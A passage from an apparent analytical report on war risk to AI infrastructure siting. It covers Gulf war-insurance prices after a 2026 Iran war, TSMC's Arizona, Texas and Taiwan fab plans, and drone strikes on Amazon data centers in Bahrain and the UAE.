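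Fear of a general disaster can even raise some prices. Eichengreen cites Robert Barro's estimate, based on the history of 35 countries, that an economic catastrophe strikes with a probability of 1.7% a year. In that kind of model, the danger lowers the return on shares and lowers the return on bonds by more, because people pay extra for assets that seem safe. Low bond yields in a safe country may therefore reflect worry about the world rather than calm.

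### War cover for a building that cannot move

Insurers have to price the risk of war in a particular place, so their quotes come closest to the hazard rate that matters for siting. Most commercial property policies contain a war exclusion, which bars claims for damage from armed conflict, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). An owner who wants protection has to buy a separate political violence policy, which covers war, terrorism and similar causes. Even then, the owner and insurer may disagree about what happened. In *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, the law firm McGuireWoods advises data center owners to test their war and cyber exclusions in advance, for cases where the attacker's identity is in dispute.

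Insurers did not foresee the 2026 Iran war. On February 13, fifteen days before it began, senior figures in the political violence market expected rates to "plateau" that year (Nandan (2026), in *PVT rates expected to 'plateau' in 2026*). By March 4 underwriters had stopped taking on new political violence risks in key Gulf states, so there was no price for new cover there (Abbott (2026), in *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks*).

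Insurers were offering quotes again in April. Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, that a policy covering $100 million of war and terrorism damage had cost $250,000 a year before the war and now cost $5 million. The most cover a data center developer could buy for one property had dropped from $3 billion to about $100 million. Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026) reports an even higher price from the rating agency S&P for Gulf real estate in general.

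| War cover in the Gulf | Yearly price, as a share of the insured value | Most available for one site |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war, according to Aon | 0.25% | $3 billion |
| April 2026, according to Aon | 5% | About $100 million |
| April 2026, according to S&P | 6–8% | Not given |

The UAE's break-even hazard was about 0.7% a year against an American site that opens on time and 1.9% against one that opens a year late. The prewar premium of 0.25% was below both, and the April premium of 5% was far above both. If the premium equaled the hazard, the war would have turned the UAE from a sensible choice into a bad one.

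The price of war insurance overstates the risk of losing a site, mostly because the insurance covers so little of it. If a policy covers the first $100 million of damage to a $10 billion campus, a drone that does $100 million of damage uses up the whole policy but destroys only 1% of the campus's value. A price of 5% for that cover is closer to the chance that something will hit the site than to the chance that the site will be lost. Insurers also charge for their costs, their profit and the scarcity of cover. If only half of the premium reflects expected claims, a 5% price implies expected claims of 2.5% of the cover.

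The quote is also for one year in the middle of a war. Suppose a company accepts 5% as the risk for the first year and expects 1% a year after that. Over a twelve-year life, this is about as harmful as a constant hazard of 1.8%, just below the 1.9% at which the UAE and a delayed American site are equally good. A company that started building in April 2026 would also install few chips before 2028, so much of the first year's danger would fall on a half-finished site. The April price was therefore a reason to stop new work in the Gulf only if a company expected the danger to last. The danger had not gone away by November, when Longley, Soon and MacDonald (2026) reported in *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide* that Iran's attacks on tankers were intensifying.

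The limit on war cover is more informative than its price. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion for a one-gigawatt site, $100 million covers 0.2% of the cost, and the prewar limit of $3 billion covered only 7%. By contrast, insurers worldwide can offer up to $15 billion of cover against ordinary dangers for one large data center, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). The owner of a giant Gulf campus has to bear nearly all the war risk or find a government to share it. A private company that builds there with its own money therefore risks a real loss.

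### Were the premiums wrong?

Insurance raises the same question as the London bonds of 1914, which is whether the price of war risk was too low. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re put Middle East losses in 2026 at more than $2 billion, against about $2.5 billion a year in premiums for all war, terrorism and political violence insurance, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *Middle East losses push WTPV market toward first unprofitable year since 9/11* (2026). *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, estimates losses of up to $3 billion. If 2026 is the first losing year in a quarter of a century, insurers as a group charged enough over that period. They may have charged too little in the Gulf and too much elsewhere, but one war is not enough to tell.

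Premiums also move for reasons unrelated to danger. American buyers of terrorism insurance paid 10.4% less on average in late 2025. Claims Journal's *Buyer's Market* (2026) attributes the drop to competition among insurers after 25 years without a major loss, and does not claim that the threat had receded. In the Gulf, premiums jumped from 0.25% to 5% partly because insurers were scarce. Peiser estimates that insurers there still had $50 billion of policies in force at the old prices, and a firm that might have to pay on those will charge a lot for more of the same risk. The broker Howden Re said in Global Reinsurance that new insurers were already entering, though cover in the most exposed territories remained hard to get.

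Government insurance also makes cover a less reliable signal of war risk. The World Bank Group's MIGA and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) exist to promote development or foreign policy, so their decisions to insure a site are partly political. Governments also step in after private insurers leave. When insurers withdrew war cover for ships near Iran in March 2026, a US-backed facility of $20 billion entered the market (Bolivar (2026), in *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market*), and it had grown to $40 billion by June (Recamara (2026), in *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*). That facility is for shipping, but Israel has a government scheme that covers war damage to property, according to Carrier Management (2026). A Gulf state that copied the Israeli scheme could make its data centers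 cheap to insure without making them safer.

### The claim of 15–20% higher building costs

Lina Tayara, a consultant to the industry, claims in a 2026 Arab News opinion column, *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*, that new Gulf data centers will cost 15–20% more to build because of hardened buildings, anti-drone systems and backup power. She cites no study, project or company for the figure.

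It also doesn't specify what the percentage applies to. For a one-gigawatt site costing $44 billion, 15–20% of the total is $6.6 billion to $8.8 billion, which would add about half to the usual cost of everything except the computing equipment. That seems a lot for thicker walls and some drone defenses. If the percentage applies only to the buildings and power systems, the extra cost is $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion, or 5–6% of the total, which is easier to believe. Even this smaller amount would be at least $210 million at 100 megawatts, more than half of the UAE's modeled advantage of about $350 million over the United States. The 15–20% is an informed guess until a builder publishes its costs.

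### Risk warnings in company filings

Companies with shares listed in the United States must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports, and many mention war. TSMC, for example, has for years warned shareholders about tension between Taiwan and China. These warnings give no probabilities, and companies have good reason to include too many, because omitting a risk that comes true can bring a lawsuit while adding a paragraph has little downside. Choosing a location commits far more money than adding a warning, though the choice can have many motives besides war risk. If a chipmaker warned of war every year from 2005 to 2025, its warnings would not help readers judge whether 2025 was more dangerous than earlier years.

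Changes in the text are more informative, because a company that names a country for the first time, or replaces "could" with an account of what happened, has had some reason to do so. Specific facts are also more informative, such as the share of revenue that depends on one island or the amount of property in one country, because a reader can use them to work out what a war would cost the company.

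A company's engineering can be better evidence of the risks it expected than the warnings in its filings. Cloud providers divide each region into several separate groups of data centers so that customers can survive the loss of one. Dalatey (2026) reported in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* that, after the strikes on its Gulf sites, Amazon said damage to several groups in Bahrain had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Amazon had prepared for a fire or a power failure in one place, but it had evidently not thought an attack on several at once likely enough to pay for protection against it.

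## Chip factories: Taiwan and the plants built abroad

In 2020 TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, planned a single $12 billion factory in Arizona, and by July 2026 the plan had grown to $265 billion. The increases followed changes in American policy, and TSMC is still building about twice as many plants in Taiwan as abroad, so the larger plan isn't clear evidence that the company has grown more worried about Taiwan.

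### Arizona since 2020

TSMC first announced its U.S. investment in May 2020, then raised the total to $40 billion in December 2022 and to more than $65 billion, for three fabs, by April 2024. In March 2025 it added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, announced another $100 billion on July 16 in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The total of $265 billion is more than four times the whole company's annual capital spending at the 2026 rate.

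The $365 billion figure President Trump gave at a ceremony in Phoenix on December 4 seems to count the same money twice. TSMC says its official investment is still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by the higher number.

Counts of the plants also differ. TSMC lists six logic fabs, which make processors, two advanced packaging plants, a research center and "several more" plants announced in July. Wei told analysts that the July money would pay for at least four plants, including both fabs and packaging plants, which brings the total for those two types to at least 12. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) also gives 12. Some press reports, such as Chen's *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term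 AI payoff in US push* (2026), describe all 12 as fabs.

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, though no part of the chip has to be that size. TSMC's N4, N3 and N2 are its 4-, 3- and 2-nanometer generations, followed by A16 and A14.

| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building finished in 2025, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
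| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Tools due from September 2027, volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16, in TSMC's 2025 plan | Early site work, no opening date |
| Fifth fab | A14 planned for Arizona, no year given | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, no opening date |
| Sixth fab | Not announced | No opening date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Under construction, due before 2029 |

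Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the tool delivery dates come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC's schedule has changed before; in December 2022 the company said it expected to make 3-nanometer chips in Arizona in 2026. A finished building also proves little, since TSMC will have spent about two years at the second fab installing tools, tuning the process and letting customers test their designs before it sells many chips made there.

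In July TSMC forecast that its foreign plants would lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. The company can easily afford this, since its margin that quarter was 67.7%. But at the sales rate TSMC forecast for the end of 2026, about $213 billion a year, a 3.5-point reduction would be about $7.5 billion a year.

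### A possible site in Texas

In September 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC was planning a second American site. Wei confirmed in October that a team had gone to Texas to assess it. He added that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk was planning, but would do so only if it ran the factory.

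A Texas filing in November gave the first details of a planned TSMC plant in Brazos County and asked for local tax breaks, according to Downing (2026) in *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the cost, most of it budgeted for 2030. Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, reported that Texas had moved ahead of further expansion in Arizona in TSMC's plans.

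TSMC can still drop the Texas plan at little cost, and it gets better terms when two states compete for the plant. Its choice between them is not evidence about the likelihood of war, because both are far from the Taiwan Strait.

### What stays in Taiwan

Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. Under that plan, about 30% of the new plants would be outside Taiwan.

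TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026 it made all its 2- and 3-nanometer chips there, and they brought in a third of its wafer revenue. The first A14 plant will be in Taichung. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025) reports an investment of $49 billion, with mass production starting in the second half of 2028. TSMC's main research center, in Hsinchu, has room for about 7,000 staff, while its Arizona research center is still at the planning stage.

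Taiwanese law is also part of the reason. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (May 2025) reported that the government was preparing tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chipmakers' foreign investments. Officials have since described the aim as an "N-2" rule, under which plants abroad must stay at least two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan.

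How much this restrains TSMC depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC describes A14 as the next full step after N2. By that count, when A14 production starts in Taiwan in 2028, the most advanced chips TSMC could make abroad would be 3-nanometer ones. If A16 also counts as a generation, TSMC could legally make N2 chips in Arizona from then on, but A16 chips there would have to wait for the generation after A14. The Arizona timetable makes sense only if A16 counts.

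TSMC is not allowed to build its newest process abroad, so building it in Taiwan doesn't show how much the company fears war. The locations of its older processes and packaging plants are better evidence, because TSMC could put those in Taiwan or abroad.

### What the hedge would save in a blockade

Wei told analysts in 2025 that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips would be in Arizona once the six-fab plan was complete. The third through sixth fabs would make these chips. If those four are the same size and the Taiwanese plants have reached their planned size, Arizona would have about 10% of the capacity with only the third fab running and about 18% with the third and fourth. The third should be running by 2030 and the fourth may be, so a fair estimate for that year is 10% to 18%, though the share could be a little higher if construction in Taiwan also runs late.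 The July pledge will hardly affect the 2030 share, because Wei refused to give a schedule and a fab takes three to five years to build.

The share outside Taiwan is much larger when every chipmaker is counted. In 2024 BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that 53% of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometers would be outside Taiwan in 2032, up from 31% in 2022. But by then that category will include processes more than a decade old, and much of the capacity belongs to Intel, which mostly makes its own designs. Nvidia could not move an order to those plants in a crisis. Wei told analysts that switching chipmakers takes about five years.

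If a blockade stopped all shipments from Taiwan for six months while TSMC made 15% of its output abroad, the company would lose about $91 billion of sales and keep $16 billion. These figures assume the sales rate forecast for the end of 2026.

The rest of the world would save more, because a finished processor sells for many times the price of the silicon. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would cut world output by about 5%, or roughly $5 trillion. If missing chips caused half of that loss, and the damage fell in proportion to the chips still available, the plants abroad would save nearly $400 billion. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second probably understates the savings, since buyers would use the remaining chips where they were worth most.

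These sums leave out the foreign plants' dependence on Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips still go through packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. A blockade in 2027 would leave Arizona with wafers that it could not turn into finished AI processors. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that the company wants to be able to do this packaging in Arizona before 2029. The Arizona plants also rely on engineers and process improvements from Taiwan, which a long blockade would cut off.

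### Fear, customers, tariffs and subsidies

If foreign plants account for 15% of TSMC's sales and lower its overall gross margin by 3.5 points, they earn about 46 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales, compared with about 70 cents in Taiwan. The foreign plants would bring in about $15 billion a year of gross profit. If fear of war were the only reason to build them, it would have to justify forgoing the additional $7.5 billion a year that TSMC would have earned by making the same chips at home.

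Building the Arizona plants as insurance against a one-year blockade of Taiwan pays off only if the chance of a blockade is at least about 50% a year. If a war destroyed the Taiwanese plants for good, ten years of profits from the Arizona plants would be worth about $93 billion at a 10% discount rate, and the break-even chance would fall to about 8% a year. If scarcity also doubled the price of chips, it would fall to about 2.5%. The risk of a permanent loss might therefore justify the Arizona plants, but the risk of a short blockade could not.

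Avoiding tariffs is a simpler reason. North American customers provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue, so a tariff that took 5% of that revenue would cost the company $8 billion a year, more than the lost margin. In August 2025, Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on chips from companies that did not build in the United States. Buyers would have paid part of it, but Arizona would have been worthwhile even if TSMC had borne only a small share.

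| TSMC's Arizona total | Announced | American policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | May 2020 | Pressure to make chips at home, no subsidy law yet |
| $40 billion | December 2022 | CHIPS Act signed four months earlier |
| Over $65 billion | April 2024 | $6.6 billion grant announced the same day |
| $165 billion | March 2025 | Tariff threats, no new grant |
| $265 billion | July 2026 | Six months after the US–Taiwan trade deal |

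The Commerce Department credits that deal with the July pledge. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan promised another $250 billion to bring over the rest of the chip supply chain. In return, under the terms Washington described in January, a chipmaker building an American plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. Once the plant is running, the allowance drops to 1.5 times. A company can therefore import more without tariffs if it always has a new American plant under construction, which gives it a reason to keep announcing plants whatever happens in the Taiwan Strait.

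Wei said TSMC's July investment was meant "to support strong multi-year demand from our leading US customers", and he thanked the federal, state and city governments for their support. Demand explains why TSMC is growing, but the company could meet that demand with factories in Taiwan. It explains the choice of Arizona only if customers want their chips made there.

Some customers pay more for chips made outside Taiwan. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports Wei as saying that TSMC's prices vary with the place of production. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that Arizona chips cost her company between 5% and 20% more. AMD still plans to make its next server processors there, and Apple is buying more than 100 million Arizona chips in 2026. These companies are paying for protection against tariffs and trouble with Washington as well as war, and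 nobody outside them knows how much they pay for each.

TSMC also has to consider its rivals. The American government backs Intel, and Samsung has large profits from memory chips to spend. In October Wei said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

The tax credit in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production, matters more than the law's grants. NIST, the agency that runs the grant program, justified TSMC's $6.6 billion award as a way to secure a reliable domestic supply of leading-edge chips. The award was about 10% of TSMC's original $65 billion plan but is only 2.5% of the current one. The tax credit grows with spending, and in 2025 Congress raised it to 35% of the cost of a chip plant, provided that construction begins by the end of 2026. On a $28 billion fab, that is nearly $10 billion. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the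 deadline, so the tax credit may explain the timing better than concern about China does.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase "silicon shield" in 2000. It can mean that China holds back from attacking Taiwan because an attack would cut off chips that its own factories need, or because the United States needs the chips too much to let Taiwan fall. Former president Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in a 2021 essay, saying the shield protects Taiwan and others from attempts to disrupt supply chains.

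American export rules have weakened the first version by stopping TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers. China still buys many less advanced Taiwanese chips, so an attack would hurt it, but it has less to lose than it did ten years ago. Both versions also assume that Chinese leaders would give up unification to avoid economic damage, which they have never said they would do. An attacker might even hope to capture the fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could run them after taking them by force, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad.

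The Arizona plants threaten the second version. In March 2025 former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC to the United States as a protection fee. President Lai Ching-te's office replied that the most advanced processes would stay in Taiwan. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, later asked Taiwan to move half of its chip production for the American market to the United States, and then 40% of its supply chain. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun refused the first request, and in February 2026 she said she had told the Americans that the second was impossible.

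Lutnick argued that a larger American share of chip production would make Taiwan safer, because a country that gets nearly all its best chips from Taiwan would hesitate to fight over it for fear of losing them. Dependence gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, but also a reason to end any war quickly on whatever terms preserve the chip supply.

Based on the estimates above, the argument will stay mostly theoretical for the rest of this decade. If 82% to 90% of TSMC's most advanced capacity is still in Taiwan in 2030, the United States will be nearly as dependent on Taiwan as it is today. The worry applies more to the late 2030s, when the plants from the July pledge might be running. TSMC also has a reason to care, because if its foreign plants weaken the shield, the much larger number of plants it keeps in Taiwan would be at greater risk.

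### Plants in other countries

Japan has paid for chip plants more consistently than most countries. It promised up to ¥1.2 trillion, about $8 billion, for two TSMC fabs in Kumamoto. The first makes older kinds of chips, including image sensors. TSMC planned the second for chips a generation or two behind the best, then upgraded the plan to 3 nanometers in early 2026. Japan is also funding Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips on the northern island of Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus started with no large customers and no experience of mass production, so its plant is better evidence of the Japanese government's fears about foreign supply than of private investors' views.

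Two chip factory projects in Germany had similar public support but opposite results. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden for more than €10 billion, and the state is paying about half. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% of the plant and will buy chips from it for cars and industrial machines. Intel planned a €30 billion complex in Magdeburg, two hours' drive away, with about €10 billion of public money. It canceled the project in July 2025, when its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much too soon without enough demand. War risk and German law were the same for both projects, but only the Dresden plant had customers as part owners.

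Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021, but it also slowed the work while it looked for customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from the plant, and the project picked up again.

The Gulf has no advanced fab. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that TSMC and Samsung had each discussed building complexes in the UAE, which could cost more than $100 billion. The obstacles included the supply of very pure water, a shortage of engineers and American fears that the technology would reach China. The UAE won a five-gigawatt data center campus within a year, although American officials also feared that the chips inside it would reach China.

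### Why fabs have spread less than data centers

A government can buy nearly everything it needs for a data center. Nvidia sells the chips, contractors put up the building, and dozens of companies know how to run it. Leading-edge manufacturing processes are not for sale, so a government that wants a leading-edge fab has to persuade TSMC, Samsung or Intel to build one, or try to create a new company, as Japan is doing. Wei told analysts in July that developing a new process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. The large data centers in the Carnegie study took 22 to 42 months.

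There is also less reason to spread out fabs than data centers. Chips are light and valuable, so a plant in Taiwan can supply every customer by air. Many laws require banks to keep data in their own country, but no law requires them to use chips made there. Data centers move abroad when local grids are full, while fabs benefit from staying close together. Suppliers of gases, chemicals and tool repairs can serve many fabs from nearby, and experienced engineers can move between plants in an afternoon.

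Those advantages are so large that new fabs in Taiwan are weak evidence that TSMC expects peace. The break-even equation counts only running costs, so depreciation, which is about a fifth of TSMC's revenue, has to be added back to both margins. A dollar of sales then earns about 90 cents in Taiwan and 66 cents abroad, or 36% more in Taiwan. Over a 20-year life at a 10% discount rate, that advantage offsets an extra risk of about 5% a year of losing the fab. TSMC could therefore go ahead with the Taichung fab even if it thought it would probably lose it within 20 years.

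## Gulf data centers before and after the 2026 Iran war

Nobody has attacked Taiwan's chip factories, so TSMC's judgment of the danger there remains untested, but the 2026 Iran war tested similar judgments about the Gulf. In May 2025 the Emirati and Saudi governments launched plans for some of the largest data centers outside the United States, and less than ten months later Iranian drones were hitting data centers in the region. The builders had in effect forecast that the Gulf would be safe enough for them, and whether the war proved them wrong depends on who they were and what they had assumed.

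### Who paid for the plans of 2025

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries announced during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It was to cover 10 square miles and use five gigawatts, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

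G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's decisions are nearly the state's. The foreign partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI was to be the main tenant. In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States.

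In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, which the kingdom's $900 billion Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. Humain planned 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). In early 2026, all the data centers in the kingdom together had a capacity of only 467 megawatts.

Gulf governments supplied much of the money for the region's data centers. Mohammed Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of capacity. He argues that no other kind of investor will pay $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. In many agreements, the Gulf state provides the capital as an incentive, which greatly reduces the American company's risk (Soliman, 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand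 AI Plans*). The Abu Dhabi campus therefore mainly reflects the UAE's forecast of its own stability, and the UAE had strong reasons to build at home whatever it expected.

Amazon's cloud data centers in Bahrain and the UAE are closer to a private company's forecast of stability, because Amazon was already running them before the 2025 deals and loses revenue when they fail. They were also the first Gulf data centers harmed in the war.

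### From the first drones to December

The war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and drones reached Amazon's data centers before dawn on March 1. Amazon at first mentioned only "objects" that caused sparks and a fire. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), Amazon said on March 2 that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. Other accounts give different numbers and dates. Soliman counts two data centers, and *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent, dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to April 30, the day Amazon issued a notice about repairs.

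The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking apps stopped working across the region.

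Repairs took far longer than Amazon first expected. MongoDB, which runs its database service on Amazon's cloud, kept a dated log for its customers. On March 2 it relayed Amazon's estimate that recovery would take at least a day. By early May the estimate was several months, and on September 3 MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) still described the disruption as ongoing. In the log, MongoDB gives no way to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain. Amazon also told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, according to a notice republished by the outage tracker StatusGator.

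Iran also threatened sites it had not hit. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The campus's location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was right. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war.

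Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but the fighting continued. On July 21 Iran struck the Amazon site in Bahrain again, saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. The United States responded by attacking an Iranian data center. By August two rounds of diplomacy had produced only temporary pauses, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026).

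On December 7, talks were still stalled. The two sides were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) lists six incidents involving tankers in the previous few days, including a projectile strike on a ship anchored off Khor Fakkan in the UAE. Anyone who invests in a Gulf data center now does so during a war, with no sign of a settlement.

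### How wrong was the forecast?

A builder's hazard rate is the yearly chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war would cost the builder its site. Suppose that in 2025 a company had put the yearly chance of a war at 10% and the chance of then losing its site at 5%. Its hazard rate would have been 0.5% a year, below the 0.7% at which the UAE's modeled advantage over an on-time American site disappears. The company could therefore have decided to build in Abu Dhabi even if it expected a war within about a decade, as long as it believed the war would spare most data centers.

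Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) cites a count by the research firm DC Byte, which found that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers had been affected in March. Amazon's three damaged sites are 1.3% of the total, but that average understates the risk to American cloud companies. Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Three out of 29 is about 10%, and the share of data centers damaged was probably higher, since some of the 29 must be offices. If the chance of war was 10% a year, an American company on that list would have faced about a 1% yearly chance of damage to a given site. That risk is too high if the company could have opened on time in the United States, but acceptable if the American site would have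 opened a year late.

These calculations count a damaged site as a total loss. Suppose instead that a strike closes a data center for nine months while the owner repairs it. For a site with a twelve-year life and a 10% discount rate, losing nine months of earnings is about a sixth as bad as losing the site permanently. A company could then accept a 4–5% yearly chance of such a strike in the UAE if the alternative were an American site that opened on time, or about 12% if the American site opened a year late. The real limits are lower, because repairs cost money and some customers never return. Still, a company that urgently needed computing power could rationally build where it expected a serious strike about once every ten years.

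The war should also raise estimates of the risk of another. It started nine months after the big announcements. A war within nine months would have had a 1.5% chance if the yearly chance was 2%, and a 7.6% chance if it was 10%. Someone who had thought the two yearly figures equally plausible should now think 10% about five times as likely as 2%.

Amazon, which had not prepared for the loss of several zones at once, bore the cost of the outage. It waived all March usage charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million (Developments Today's *A regional cloud outage turns into a long reconstruction job*), and kept billing suspended during repairs (Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026)). At the March rate, ten months without charges would come to $1.5 billion. Amazon's net loss is smaller because it moved many customers to its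 data centers elsewhere, where they presumably pay. Amazon says a large number are already running their applications successfully from other parts of the world.

### The new plan for Abu Dhabi

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after Iran's first attacks. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly changing the five-gigawatt project, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with some extra protection against air attack.

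Officials are also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Three of the sources said that the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. It is also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not find out how close the plan is to final or what it will cost. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project to meet the security standards for critical infrastructure.

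Little besides the war had changed since 2025, so the new plan probably reflects a new view of the danger. The first design put all five gigawatts on one site close to an American air base, and officials would be unlikely to have chosen that design if they had expected an Iranian attack. They are finishing the first phase there because the buildings already exist, so its completion is weak evidence of whether they would choose the same site again.

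Spreading data centers across many sites means that one hit can damage only a fraction of the network, and an attacker has to find and reach each site separately. But each site needs its own substation and cooling plant, and air defenses have to cover more places. The mountains are in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is the closest emirate to the Strait of Hormuz, and Fujairah is next to Khor Fakkan, where the tanker was hit. Rock protects a server hall from drones, but not the power lines and cooling equipment outside. An underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, so a million square feet would cost over $2 billion.

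Soliman is more confident about air defense. By his figures, 253 of Iran's 5,208 drones and 150 of its 2,201 ballistic missiles hit something through May 6, so the defenses stopped about 95% of the drones and 93% of the missiles. He concludes that defending AI data centers is feasible. But a large attack on a single site could still get through. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one hit with 14 drones and a 95% chance with 60. Better defenses around the most valuable sites would lower the attacker's chances. Soliman asks whether a state should protect a data center like a hospital or like a military base, and whether a 50-megawatt site deserves the same protection as a five-gigawatt one. Guarding a few large sites is cheaper than guarding a whole country, which is an argument against dispersal.

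### OpenAI's unsigned lease

OpenAI had less to lose in Abu Dhabi than companies that had already paid for construction. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had not signed the lease for its data center there and that the deal appeared to be on hold. The Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) summarized the article in *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). OpenAI did not comment to the *Journal*, but it told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure with the UAE.

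The Abu Dhabi lease could be unsigned for several reasons, including disagreement over the price. But OpenAI signed the 20-year lease in Ohio in August, so its hesitation in Abu Dhabi probably has a local cause, and the *Journal* linked the pause to the damage in the Gulf. The two leases are not fully comparable, because Nvidia guarantees much of the Ohio financing.

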